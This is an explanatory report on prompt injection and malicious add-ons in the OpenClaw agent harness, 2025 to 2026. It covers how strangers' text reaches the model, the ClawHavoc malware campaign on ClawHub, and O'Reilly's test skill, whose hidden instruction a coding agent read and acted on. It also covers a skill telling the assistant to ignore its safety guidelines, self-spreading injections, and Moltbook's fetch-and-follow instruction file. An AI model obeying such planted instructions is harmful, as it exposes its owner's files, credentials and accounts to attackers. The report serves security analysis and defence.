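# Prompt injection between agents and malicious skills in OpenClaw, 2025 to 2026

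## What OpenClaw is and how other people's text reaches an agent

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that connects a large language model to a person's own computer and messaging accounts so the model can carry out tasks there. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. He renamed it CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot on 2 January 2026. He changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, and to OpenClaw three days later. On 14 February Steinberger announced that he would join OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would take over stewardship of the project. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of active installations at more than 40,000, based on the project's own telemetry from April 2026.

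OpenClaw is an agent harness, a program that gives a language model tools, files, memory and message channels. It has no model of its own, so the user connects a backend model, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and talks to the agent through a messaging app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal. The agent is the harness and model together, and it can run shell commands, change files, browse the web and send messages from the user's accounts.

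An OpenClaw agent reads much text that its owner did not write, including group chats, emails, web pages, add-ons from a public marketplace and, since January 2026, posts by other people's agents. Attackers and researchers have planted instructions in such text, and attackers have also used it to deliver malware. The effect of a planted instruction depends on how OpenClaw passes text to the model and what it then lets the model do.

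### From a group message to a tool call

Suppose Ana runs OpenClaw on her laptop and is in a WhatsApp group where her neighbours are planning a street party. OpenClaw works through her WhatsApp account rather than one of its own, so it can see the groups she is in. Ben, a neighbour, writes that the tables arrive at nine. Later, Ana mentions the agent in the group and asks it to save the plan in a file.

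Both messages first reach the gateway, a background process on Ana's laptop that handles routing, authentication and sessions, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. In version 2026.6.9, the gateway checks first whether the owner has enabled group messages, then whether the group and sender are on her allowlist, and then whether the message mentions the agent, according to OpenClaw's *Groups*. Ben's message doesn't mention the agent, so the gateway stores it as context without starting a run. Ana's message passes every check and starts a run. The mention requirement was still the default in September 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration*.

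OpenClaw's *Agent loop* divides a run into six stages: intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming of the reply, and persistence (saving the record). Context assembly matters most for the spread of other people's text. A model's context window is the text it uses to produce its next words. OpenClaw fills it with standing instructions, tool descriptions, files from Ana's workspace, a list of skills and the earlier conversation. It then adds the group messages sent since the agent's last reply, including Ben's, under a label that introduces them as background. A second label marks Ana's request as the message the model should answer.

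The backend model reads all of this and produces text, which may include a structured request to use a tool, in this case the tool that writes files, with a file name and some contents. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. OpenClaw posts the answer to the group. Nobody has to approve the steps in between. Under the default settings in OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, even shell commands run on the owner's machine without a confirmation prompt.

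Ben's words are now in a file on Ana's laptop, although the gateway never accepted an order from him. This is intended behavior, and it is useful in a street-party group. But it means the allowlist controls who can trigger the agent, not whose words the model sees. OpenClaw's developers make the same distinction. They offer a setting that hides quoted or earlier messages by people outside the allowlist from the model, but in June 2026 its effect still varied between messaging services, and the default kept such text as received. If Ana drops the mention requirement for a group, OpenClaw by default treats ordinary chatter there as requests from a user.

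### One stream of text

The labels around Ben's remark are also text. A language model takes its input as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), which includes Ana's request, Ben's remark and the instructions in an add-on. Special marker tokens separate the developer's instructions from a user's turn, and companies train their models to give the developer's part more weight, but this training can fail. An operating system has code that blocks access to a locked file however the request is worded, but no comparable code prevents a model from deciding to act on a sentence in its context window.

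The model has to infer where a sentence came from and how much authority it has, and it can get either wrong. Zhang and colleagues go further and write that messages from any participant in a channel carry equal weight in the context window. That is too strong, since their own trials found that some backend models followed planted instructions far more readily than others.

The separation can also break at a lower level. Some servers that people use to run their own models treat marker text typed by a stranger as a real marker, so a web page could open a fake turn in the name of the user or the system. OpenClaw deletes known markers from outside material before the model receives it, and encloses fetched pages, emails and attachments in labels that mark them as untrusted. Its developers write that deleting the markers closes one specific bypass and does not replace the program's other protections.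 They describe the safety rules in the agent's standing instructions as "soft guidance only" and say that hard limits come from tool restrictions, approval prompts, allowlists and the sandbox, an isolated container in which the agent's tools can run without changing the real computer.

### What loads automatically

OpenClaw keeps an agent's standing instructions in plain text files in a folder called the workspace. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md describes the agent's persona and limits, USER.md is a profile of the owner, and MEMORY.md holds long-term notes. The owner can edit all of them, and so can the agent, which has tools for writing files.

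According to OpenClaw's *System prompt* documentation for version 2026.5.7, these files enter the context window on every turn, up to 12,000 characters per file and 60,000 in total by default. An August 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* omits TOOLS.md and HEARTBEAT.md from the list and states that the files load on the first turn of a new session. In both accounts the files load automatically, so anything written in AGENTS.md reaches the model in the next session, no matter who wrote it. Group chats and private chats have separate transcripts, but a single agent uses the same workspace and memory for both, so a note it saves during a group conversation can turn up later in a private one.

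The agent keeps daily notes in separate files and normally searches them only when it needs something. However, OpenClaw may load recent notes once after the user resets a conversation.

A skill is an add-on stored as a folder with a file called SKILL.md. The file starts with a name and a short description, followed by instructions for a task, such as editing images or summarising a document. The folder may also hold scripts. Anyone can look for skills on ClawHub, the project's public marketplace, and copy one into the workspace with a single command. OpenClaw's standing instructions also point the model to ClawHub as a place to find skills. Zhang and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, any user could publish there subject only to automated malware scanning, with no compulsory review of the code.

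The sources disagree about how OpenClaw loads skills. Zhang and colleagues write that it puts all files, including skills, into the model's instructions at load time. According to the project's documentation, only the name, description and file path of each available skill load automatically, and the model opens the full SKILL.md when it judges the skill relevant. Zhang and colleagues worked with a release from March and the documentation is for one from May, so the behaviour may have changed, but the documentation is more specific and a better guide to the project's own program. It implies that the model doesn't read most of an installed skill until a matching task comes up, but that the description, which the skill's publisher wrote, is always loaded.

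Some of this reading happens during the heartbeat, a scheduled turn in which the agent checks for work without waiting for a message from its owner. By default, OpenClaw runs a heartbeat every 30 minutes, or every hour with certain Anthropic logins. It runs in the main session, which also receives the owner's direct messages unless she separates them. The owner can put a checklist for the heartbeat in HEARTBEAT.md. If Ana's checklist includes looking through her inbox or a forum, the agent will fetch strangers' text several times a day while she is doing something else.

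| Text | Usual author | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, USER.md | Owner or agent | Automatically |
| MEMORY.md | Owner or agent | Automatically, if the file exists |
| Daily memory notes | Agent | On demand, sometimes after a reset |
| Name and description of a skill | Publisher of the skill | Automatically, for each available skill |
| Full text of SKILL.md | Publisher of the skill | When the model opens the file |
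| Unmentioned group messages | Members of the group | With the next message that triggers the agent |
| Web pages, emails, forum posts | Anyone | When the agent fetches them or a channel delivers them |

### Prompt injection and malicious skills

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction from its user. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name in September 2022, by analogy with attacks that insert database commands through a web form. Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in early 2023.

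In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the agent, as when Ben messages Ana's agent and talks it into sending him her calendar. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in a web page, email, document or log file, and the agent reads it while doing a task its owner set. Restricting who can message the agent stops direct injection but does little against indirect injection. OpenClaw's developers warn that an agent only its owner can message is still open to injection through anything it reads, and they say prompt injection "is not solved". They recommend strong recent models for any agent with tools, because smaller and older models are easier to manipulate. They also suggest having a separate agent without tools read untrusted material and pass on a summary. This limits what a successful injection can do directly, but the summary is still derived from the untrusted text.

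A cross-agent prompt injection is planted text that reaches one user's agent from or through another user's agent. The agent that passes the text on does not have to belong to an attacker. It may have read the text somewhere, accepted it as true, and repeated it.

A malicious skill is one that its publisher wrote to harm the person who installs it. The harm can come through code in the folder, instructions to the agent, or instructions to the human, such as a "setup step" that asks the reader to install something by hand. Only the instructions to the agent are prompt injection. The rest is conventional malware or fraud distributed through an agent marketplace, and a backend model that resisted every injection would not protect an owner who follows the setup steps herself.

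Text in a skill also reaches the model with more authority than text on a web page. OpenClaw can wrap a web page in labels that mark it as untrusted, but a skill's instructions arrive as guidance that the owner chose to install, and the program's standing instructions explain how to load them. On one page, the developers advise owners to treat third-party skills "as untrusted code" and to read them before use. In the general security guidance, they advise owners to treat skill folders as trusted code and to restrict who can change them. The first piece of advice applies when an owner is deciding whether to install a skill, and the second applies once it is installed. Only the owner can read the skill before trusting it, and many owners will skip that step.

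### One trusted operator

OpenClaw's developers designed it for a single person, and their May 2026 guidance assumes one trusted operator for each gateway. By July the guidance also covered a team whose members trust each other, and the current trust model keeps that rule. People who do not trust each other should run separate gateways, preferably on separate machines or user accounts. Within one gateway, everyone who can message an agent that has tools shares the authority the owner gave it. If a company lets its whole Slack workspace write to one agent, any employee can prompt that agent to run a command or open a file within the limits of its settings. Unless the owner changes the defaults, an agent outside a sandbox can also read and message the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway.

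This design is sensible for a private assistant. Ana can already open her own files and run any command on her laptop, so she gains no new power when an agent does these things at her request. A confirmation prompt before each command would catch some of the model's mistakes, but the assistant could then no longer work while she is away. By default, an unknown person who sends a direct message receives a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. The developers advise owners to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to rely on the model's judgement last, because they assume that somebody will manage to manipulate the model.

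The gateway's pairing code and allowlist verify who is speaking to the agent, but harmful text can also come from people who never spoke to it. In a group chat, people who aren't allowed to command the agent still write some of what it reads. A skill puts a stranger's instructions in the agent's workspace. On a forum for agents, the gateway's checks on senders hardly apply, because the agent fetches the posts itself as part of a task its owner approved.

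The developers apply the same assumption to security reports. They close a report of prompt injection without action unless the attacker also got past an access rule, an approval or the sandbox. This policy is defensible, because no patch to the harness can make a backend model immune, and counting every manipulated reply as a bug would produce an endless list. But the default settings weaken the case for it. The developers ask owners to limit the damage a manipulated model can do, yet by default OpenClaw runs shell commands without approval and, according to the May 2026 guidance, leaves the sandbox off. With those settings, an injection can reach the owner's files and accounts without bypassing any control, so the project would not classify it as a vulnerability.

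### Three patterns of spread

A prompt injection against one person's agent mainly affects that person. It becomes a wider problem when the same text reaches many agents, which has happened, or could happen, through different routes.

On a marketplace, one publisher can reach many agents. For example, a cooking skill on ClawHub might instruct agents to convert every recipe to grams. If 2,000 people install it and their agents use it, all 2,000 agents will follow that instruction without any contact with one another. A skill reaches roughly as many agents as it has installations. The marketplace's operators can stop new installations by taking down a single listing, but copies already in people's workspaces remain until somebody deletes them. ClawHavoc, a campaign of malicious skills on ClawHub covered in the next section, used this route.

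In chats and forums, many agents can read what any one agent posts. For example, an agent might post a tip that a morning summary reads better with the weather at the top. Some agents that read it adopt the idea, and one later posts its own tip about calendars. Every reader is also a possible source, so there is no single publisher to remove, though a given tip may not spread beyond its first readers. The main example is Moltbook, a forum where agents have read each other's posts since January 2026.

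Self-replication adds one element, an instruction to pass the text on. A chain letter is the familiar harmless version: a post asks each agent to add a greeting from its home city to its next message and to repeat the request underneath. Each transfer from a carrier to a new agent is a hop. Whether the letter dies out depends on simple arithmetic. If each carrier's message reaches *n* agents that have not yet seen it, and a share *p* of them comply and pass it on, then each carrier produces on average

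*R* = *n* × *p*

new carriers. With 20 new readers and a compliance rate of 10 per cent, *R* is 2, and the fifth hop alone yields 2⁵ = 32 new carriers from a single start. With the same 20 readers and a rate of 4 per cent, *R* is 0.8, and the chain fades. The calculation is idealised, because agents in the same few groups soon run out of peers that have not seen the message, and because a model that rewrites the text may damage the part that makes it spread. It does mean that a defence can stop an outbreak without stopping every infection. It only has to keep *R* below one.

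An attack can also combine these routes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with self-spreading instructions, infected agents recommended a malicious skill to newcomers in a shared chat, while the ClawHub marketplace hosted the skill's text.

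## November 2025 to February 2026: malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw suddenly became popular in January 2026, about two months after it was made public. At the end of that month, during the few days when the program was called Moltbot, The Stack reported that it had 83,000 stars on GitHub, the site where the project publishes its code, and 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reported more than 100,000. A star is a kind of bookmark, so it measures interest better than use. A scan on 31 January, reported in Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026), found 21,639 copies that anyone on the internet could reach. That is a rough minimum for the number in use, because OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on.

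The marketplace grew even faster. The security company Koi (2026) counted 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February and more than 10,700 by 16 February. By then, security researchers had been publishing warnings for three weeks, and attackers had been uploading malware for almost as long.

### Open gateways

The earliest warnings concerned OpenClaw's gateway. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing company Dvuln, found hundreds of gateways that strangers could reach over the internet. MITRE (2026), a research organisation that keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, dates the finding to 25 January. *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026) quotes O'Reilly as saying that eight of the gateways he examined by hand had no authentication, so anyone who found them could run commands and read the configuration. The others he examined had varying levels of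 protection. HackingPassion, a personal blog, reports that his search found more than 1,800 control panels, but it also says that eight were completely open.

*Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) traces the problem to two default settings. Until late January, authentication on the gateway was off by default. The gateway also treated any connection that arrived through a reverse proxy as coming from the owner's computer. A reverse proxy is a program that accepts requests from outside and passes them to another program, and people use one to reach a home server when they are away. If Ana sets one up on her laptop to open her agent's control page on her phone, the gateway receives every request from the proxy, which runs on the same laptop, so it lets in everyone the proxy lets in.

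According to O'Reilly, quoted in Krebs on Security (2026), an intruder who got that far could get the configuration file with every credential the agent uses, along with months of private messages and attachments, and could write to the owner's contacts in her name. The intruder could also filter or change what the agent showed the owner. MITRE adds that prompts typed into an open chat window led to administrator rights inside the container where the agent ran.

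Attackers were already looking for such machines. Fogel and Cohen put a decoy gateway online and saw the first probes within minutes. Within hours, attackers were sending requests built for the gateway's own protocol. Because the gateway had no real user, the experiment counted attempts and doesn't show how many people were harmed. The Censys total doesn't show this either, since a control page that strangers can reach may still require a password.

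### O'Reilly's test skill

O'Reilly ran his next experiment through the marketplace, then called ClawdHub. MITRE dates the experiment to 26 January. He published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", advertised as a way to think and make decisions like Elon Musk, and hid an instruction in it that made the agent contact his server. The case record *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill*, which draws on MITRE's ATLAS data, lists the steps.

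O'Reilly first made his skill look popular. ClawdHub showed a download count beside each listing, and users could sort by popularity. O'Reilly told The Stack that the site did not limit repeated requests or check whether the same person was downloading again, so a short script raised his count to more than 4,000. MITRE's summary describes this as over 4,000 downloads within an hour, which is misleading because O'Reilly's own script made those requests. The false count then attracted real users, and developers in seven countries downloaded the skill before he ended the test.

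The hidden instruction was in a secondary file, and ClawdHub's listing did not show all of a skill's files, so even someone who read the listing carefully could miss it. In the case record, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked what Elon would do. The model opened every file in the skill, read the planted instruction and treated it as part of the task. Claude Code then asked the user to confirm the command in the instruction. O'Reilly had registered a web address that closely resembled ClawdHub's, so the request looked routine and the user approved it. The command only contacted the server and showed a warning about installing skills without reading them.

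O'Reilly thinks confirmation prompts fail more generally because agents show them so often that people stop reading and click "Allow", as they did with the security prompts in Windows Vista. That is plausible, though his test did not measure it. OpenClaw's documented default omits even this weak check and runs shell commands without any prompt.

He also told The Stack that users can no longer protect themselves by reading a program first, because a skill may look innocent and its effect depends on how the model interprets it. His own test only partly supports this, since the instruction was in readable text and a user who opened every file would have found it. The marketplace's incomplete listing hid the instruction more than the model's unpredictability did.

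In a further test, O'Reilly uploaded an image file containing a script that ran on ClawdHub's site and played a song from *The Matrix* over a picture of dancing lobsters. The same flaw could have let an attacker take over a visitor's session. If that visitor published skills, the attacker would have been able to publish under a trusted name that already had real downloads.

O'Reilly told 404 Media that Steinberger responded quickly to the reports and began pushing fixes. In public, Steinberger was more exasperated, writing on X that OpenClaw was a free hobby project less than three months old and that most non-technical people should not install it.

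### Cisco's test

Chang, Narajala and Habler of Cisco ran "What Would Elon Do?" on OpenClaw and examined the skill with Skill Scanner, a free tool announced in the same article. The scanner reported nine problems, rating two critical and five high. One critical finding was an instruction to send data to a server controlled by the skill's author without telling the user. The other was a prompt injection directing the assistant to ignore its safety guidelines and run the command without asking. Chang and colleagues called the skill "functionally malware" and concluded that OpenClaw "fails decisively".

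Chang and colleagues describe it only as a third-party skill and do not mention O'Reilly. But it is almost certainly the skill he built as a demonstration, because the name matches and so does the detail that someone artificially raised it to first place in the repository. The server that received the data only logged requests. Cisco's article should therefore not count as evidence of a second malicious skill in the wild. It does add a test on OpenClaw itself, whereas the case record describes Claude Code. But a single skill is weak evidence for judging the whole program, and Chang and colleagues do not name the backend model, which can determine whether an injection works.

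### The publishing rule

Any GitHub account more than one week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. The rule stops attackers from publishing immediately from a new account, but hardly affects those who set up several accounts and wait.

Nothing else seems to have prevented attackers from publishing malicious skills. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports no evidence that any security tool scanned the listings. OpenSourceMalware's researchers, who had experience with malware in older code repositories, found their first malicious skill on ClawHub within minutes. Many of the harmful commands were in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md, where even a simple scanner might have caught them. ClawHub's scanning partnership with VirusTotal, which checks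 files with many antivirus programs, began only afterwards.

### ClawHavoc

The earliest malicious upload in OpenSourceMalware's timeline is from 27 January, one day after O'Reilly's test. It was a supposed trading bot for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. A small wave of uploads followed until 29 January, and a much larger one came between 31 January and 2 February. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov ran an audit with help from his own OpenClaw agent and checked each finding himself. Koi then named the main campaign ClawHavoc.

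Suppose Ana searches ClawHub for a skill to summarise YouTube videos and finds one with a suitable name and a professional-looking description. It could be one of the 57 ClawHavoc skills that Koi found posing as YouTube tools. Another 111 posed as cryptocurrency tools, and others claimed to track share prices, connect to Gmail or keep software up to date. A further 29 had names that imitated ClawHub's own command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped its name. Koi's counts are approximate, because its category totals add up to 345, ten more than its total for the campaign. Many of the skills were copies of each other with a few random characters added to the name. OpenSourceMalware lists 28 versions of one auto-updater from a single account.

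Ana reads in the description that the skill needs another program to work. The attack depends on this false prerequisite. In the early skills that OpenSourceMalware examined, the documentation was 500 to 700 lines long. Most of it described trading features credibly, but a large warning about the missing tool appeared repeatedly, including in the troubleshooting section.

On Windows, the instructions led to a password-protected archive on GitHub that contained a program. On a Mac, they led to a page on a text-sharing site with a script to paste into Terminal, the Mac's command window. The readable part of the script mentioned an official-looking address that the script never contacted. The rest was encoded and fetched a second script from the attacker's server, and that second script downloaded and started the malware. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw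 Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) compares the method to ClickFix, an older fraud in which a web page persuades visitors to run a command themselves to fix an invented problem.

Koi and OpenSourceMalware describe a version of the attack that deceives only a person. Ana believes the setup instructions and runs the command herself, and her backend model may not have read any of the skill.

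An agent could also take the same step. If Ana asks hers to set up the skill, or if it opens SKILL.md during a task and reads that a tool is missing, the model has to judge whether the requirement is genuine. If it judges wrongly, OpenClaw's default settings let the command run without anyone's approval. The model may also believe the instructions and advise its owner to install the program. O'Reilly had warned in January that an attacker who controls a skill also gains "a trusted voice", because the assistant will explain in a friendly way why a dangerous step is necessary. Neither Koi nor OpenSourceMalware reports how often an agent, rather than its owner, ran the command.

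The last step is an infostealer, malware that collects passwords, keys and wallet data and sends them to the attacker. Koi identified the Mac version as Atomic Stealer, or AMOS, which its makers rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, documents and the keys developers use to log in to servers, and it looks for more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program recorded keystrokes. The malware is not specific to AI agents, but a computer that runs OpenClaw is an unusually good target because it probably holds the credentials for the owner's mail, chats and model accounts.

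OpenSourceMalware analysed a Mac file of the same size from the same server and identified it as a new strain of a different family, NovaStealer. Koi's identification of AMOS has more support, because Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, reports that the security company Trend Micro separately confirmed AMOS in ClawHub skills. The difference would be small for a victim, because both descriptions list much the same stolen data.

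### Hidden code and stolen credentials

Koi's first audit found six malicious skills outside ClawHavoc. Three of them used the same trick with a different invented tool, AuthTool. Koi lists them separately because of their technique, but their Mac commands contacted the same server as ClawHavoc's, and OpenSourceMalware treats them as part of the same operation.

Two other skills hid the attack in their code instead of using a false prerequisite. Both offered a Polymarket search function that appeared to work. Whenever somebody searched for a market, a command far down among hundreds of ordinary lines opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets the attacker run commands on it. An infostealer takes a fixed list of things, but attackers with a reverse shell can look around, install more software and keep their access. The attacker's server was still responding when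 Koi tested it.

The user is deceived once here, when she installs the skill. After that, the model does what she asks by calling a search function that also contains an attack. The model has not accepted a false instruction, so better resistance to prompt injection would not help unless the model also inspected the code.

The sixth skill posed as a weather tool. Its script read the file where OpenClaw kept its secret settings and sent the contents to a public web service that collects incoming data. Such a file can hold the keys to the owner's model account and other connected services. Koi found the script simple. The attacker needed no malware because a skill's script could read the file directly.

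Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes a fake copy of ClawHub's tool that opened reverse shells. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)*, dated 5 February 2026, lists five techniques seen in skills: remote execution, propagation, persistence, data theft and changes to an agent's later behaviour. The audit *ClawdPwned* names a shopping skill that collected full credit card details and made purchases on its own. This skill is harder to classify, because any skill that buys things needs a means of payment, and *ClawdPwned* calls the skills on its list only "likely malicious".

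### Why the counts differ

Published counts of malicious skills from these weeks range from 49 to 1,184. Several groups besides Koi and OpenSourceMalware produced counts. Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of the antivirus company Antiy, published *ClawHavoc*, and VPN Central gives its totals. Unit 42's report includes the figure from the security company Bitdefender. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) studied 3,984 skills for the software-security company Snyk in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. Snyk (2026) separately looked for skills that handle credentials badly.

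| Source | Date in 2026 | Sample | Result | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | About 1 February | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 (11.9%) | Malicious skills, 335 from one campaign |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | Skills from seven accounts | 386 | Malicious skills |
| VPN Central, from Antiy | 5 February | Packages from 12 accounts | 1,184 | Malicious packages |
| Unit 42, from Bitdefender | Early February | Skills from the first few weeks | About 17% | Skills with malicious payloads |
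| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Early February | 3,984 skills | 76 (1.9%) | Confirmed malicious payloads |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | 2,556 skills | 49 (1.9%) | Likely malicious skills |
| Koi | 16 February | More than 10,700 skills | 824 (about 7.7%) | Malicious skills |
| Snyk | 3 February | 3,984 skills | 283 (7.1%) | Insecure skills that expose credentials |

The totals from Koi and OpenSourceMalware cover largely the same skills, a few days apart, so adding them together would count many skills twice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* names Paul McCarty as the researcher behind the OpenSourceMalware total. He published his report on 1 February and updated it on each of the next two days while uploads continued. Reported counts changed quickly that week. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users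 on ClawHub* cites an early version of McCarty's work with at least 14 skills, and ThaiCERT's notice of 4 February gives more than 230 for the days up to 1 February. McCarty's final figure is slightly too high because he counted by publisher and included three skills that his own list marks as not malicious. Without them, the total is 383.

Antiy's count of 1,184 packages is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Koi found fewer eleven days later, when the marketplace was much bigger. If all of Antiy's packages had been online together on 5 February, they would have equalled about 30 per cent of the 3,984 skills Snyk scanned that week, and no audit found a share near that. The most likely explanation is that Antiy counted everything the 12 accounts had ever uploaded, including listings ClawHub had already removed and repeated versions of the same skill. One account supplied 677 of the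 packages, while the largest publisher in McCarty's count two days earlier had 354 skills.

Removals may also explain the low counts. McCarty noted that ClawHub had deleted the account with the 354 skills. Without them, his total drops to 32. An audit after the deletion would therefore have found a few dozen malicious skills where Koi had found hundreds, which is consistent with the results of 49 and 76. Definitions also matter, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted only payloads they could confirm. The sample is uncertain too, because they describe the 3,984 skills as coming from several marketplaces, while Snyk's credential study gives the same number as the total for ClawHub alone.

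Bitdefender's 17 per cent is a share of the skills it analysed, and whether it applies to the whole marketplace depends on how the company chose them. Part of the disagreement may come from the scanning tools. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Rivera, Appel and Paz, later compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69 per cent of cases, and any two scanners both flagged at most 10.4 per cent of the skills that either one flagged.

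Koi's 11.9 per cent is the best estimate of the malicious share of listings at the start of February. It covers the whole marketplace on one date, and few of the 335 ClawHavoc skills are likely to be false alarms, because they used nearly identical tactics. But one publisher raised the percentage considerably by uploading dozens of copies. The percentage also doesn't measure a user's risk of choosing a malicious skill, because hardly anybody picks skills at random. By 16 February the share had fallen to about 7.7 per cent, although the number of malicious skills had more than doubled, because other publishers were adding skills faster than the attackers were. Koi found that the campaign had spread to new disguises by then, including fake security scanners, and attackers reused the method in later months.

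### Insecure skills

The 283 skills in Snyk's credential study are working skills, some of them popular, whose instructions cause an agent to expose passwords or keys. Snyk states that they "are not active malware". For example, an honest but careless author might write a mail skill that has the agent copy the account password into its notes. The agent may load those notes again later, and someone else could inject an instruction to reveal the password.

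Several widely repeated numbers mix malicious skills with skills that have security flaws. The title of a Snyk (2026) post on its general survey gives a count of 1,467 malicious payloads. That is the number of skills with a security flaw of any kind, 36.8 per cent of the 3,984 surveyed, and the survey confirmed only 76 skills as malicious. The survey also found that 13.4 per cent of skills had at least one critical issue, whether or not the author meant harm. In the Cisco article, Chang and colleagues cite research in which 26 per cent of 31,000 agent skills had at least one vulnerability. Those skills came from a wider pool than ClawHub, and a vulnerability is usually a mistake.

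A marketplace should remove a malicious skill and ban its publisher, whereas an insecure skill needs a fix, which its author will probably be glad to make. Either kind can let someone else obtain the agent owner's credentials, but an insecure skill does no damage until an attacker exploits it.

### Removals, downloads and victims

ClawHub took skills down in early February, with mixed results. Snyk's researchers found the fake copy of ClawHub's tool on 2 February. It was gone the next day, but later that day they found that the attacker had uploaded a renamed version. McCarty had tried several times to reach Steinberger and the marketplace's administrators, and he took Steinberger's eventual reply to mean that the team would not remove the skills. McCarty's own page, however, shows that ClawHub had deleted three of the publishers' accounts. Most of the skills were still available in the project's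 public archive on GitHub. Pluto Security's *Clawing Out* adds that other skill marketplaces amplify the risk, so removing a skill from ClawHub does not end it.

It is unclear how many people these skills reached. McCarty attributes almost 7,000 downloads to the publisher with 354 skills, an average of about 20 per skill. Snyk reports 7,743 downloads for the fake ClawHub tool alone. O'Reilly had shown days earlier that anyone could raise a download count with a simple script, and attackers had a motive to do so. Researchers' scans may also have added to the counts, because an audit of the whole marketplace has to obtain every skill.

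Even a genuine download did not necessarily lead to an infection. With a ClawHavoc skill, the owner or her agent still had to follow the instructions for the false prerequisite, and the malware had to be compatible with the computer and get past any antivirus program. With the reverse-shell skills, ordinary use was enough to trigger the attack. None of the reports gives the proportion of downloads that ended in theft.

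The published evidence does not confirm any victim or financial loss from these campaigns. Koi names no victims, and OpenSourceMalware gives no number of infected computers. A summary of an article in The Register, *DIY AI bot farm OpenClaw is a security 'dumpster fire'*, mentions at least one skill that "exfiltrated cryptocurrency", but it does not identify the skill, an owner or a sum. The phrase may describe what the skill could do rather than an actual theft.

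That is weak evidence that nobody lost anything. An infostealer needs to run only once, and someone whose wallet is emptied a week later has little reason to suspect a video summariser skill. O'Reilly told The Stack in January that tools for investigating a compromised agent did not yet exist.

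## From January 2026: agents reading each other's posts on Moltbook

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026, and thousands of people connected their agents to it while attackers were uploading the first malicious skills to ClawHub. The forum looks like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes in topic boards called submolts, and humans are only supposed to watch. Schlicht wrote on X that an AI system had built the site and that he hadn't written any of the code. On 30 January, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) described how the site worked. The home page showed 32,912 agents that day, and the site's claimed total was 1.5 million a day later.

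### How an agent joined

Suppose Ana wants her agent to join Moltbook. She sends it a link to the site's skill.md file and asks it to follow the instructions. The agent saves that file and three companion files in its skills folder, then registers an account through the site's API, the interface other programs use to exchange data with it. Moltbook issues the agent a key for posting, and Ana posts on X to confirm that the agent is hers.

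Following skill.md, the agent also adds an entry to its own HEARTBEAT.md, the checklist for OpenClaw's scheduled turns. In the version Willison quotes, an agent that has not checked Moltbook for four hours should fetch the site's heartbeat.md, follow it, and record the time. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version with a 30-minute interval. The site probably shortened the interval during February, which would have raised the maximum from six checks a day to 48.

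During a check, Ana's agent follows the steps in the file it has just fetched. It reads the feed and may comment on a post or write one. The posts and comments it reads enter the context window as tool results, by default in the same session as Ana's private messages. When her agent posts a reply, other agents may read it at their next check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes this loop as the reason prompt injection is a structural risk on such a site.

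Each check therefore brings in both instructions from Moltbook, which the agent is told to follow, and posts from strangers, which it is only meant to read. The backend model has to distinguish between them.

### Control of the instruction file

Willison was more worried about the file than the posts. He described the mechanism as "fetch and follow instructions from the internet every four hours" and hoped the owner would never betray the site's users or lose control of it to an intruder.

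An installed ClawHub skill stays the same until someone updates it, but agents fetched Moltbook's heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server at every check. Anyone who could edit that file could send the same text to every subscribed agent within a few hours, without writing a post or persuading anyone to install anything. OpenClaw labels fetched pages as untrusted, but a file in the agent's own workspace contained an instruction to follow this one. A good backend model might still have refused an obviously harmful step. ClawHub's security scan marked a Moltbook skill as suspicious partly because its operator could change the instructions after installation.

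None of the studies of Moltbook reports a hostile change to the file, but Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the effects of ordinary changes. They compared 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March with 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and found six changes. New rate limits and content filters altered the agents' behaviour immediately. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had almost no effect until the site made it a step in the checklist. Daily posts halved after the site redesigned the heartbeat at the start of March.

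The rate limits are weak evidence that agents follow instructions, because a server can enforce a limit whether or not an agent reads about it. The voting advice is better evidence, because agents ignored it in a reference document but followed it once it was in the list of things to do.

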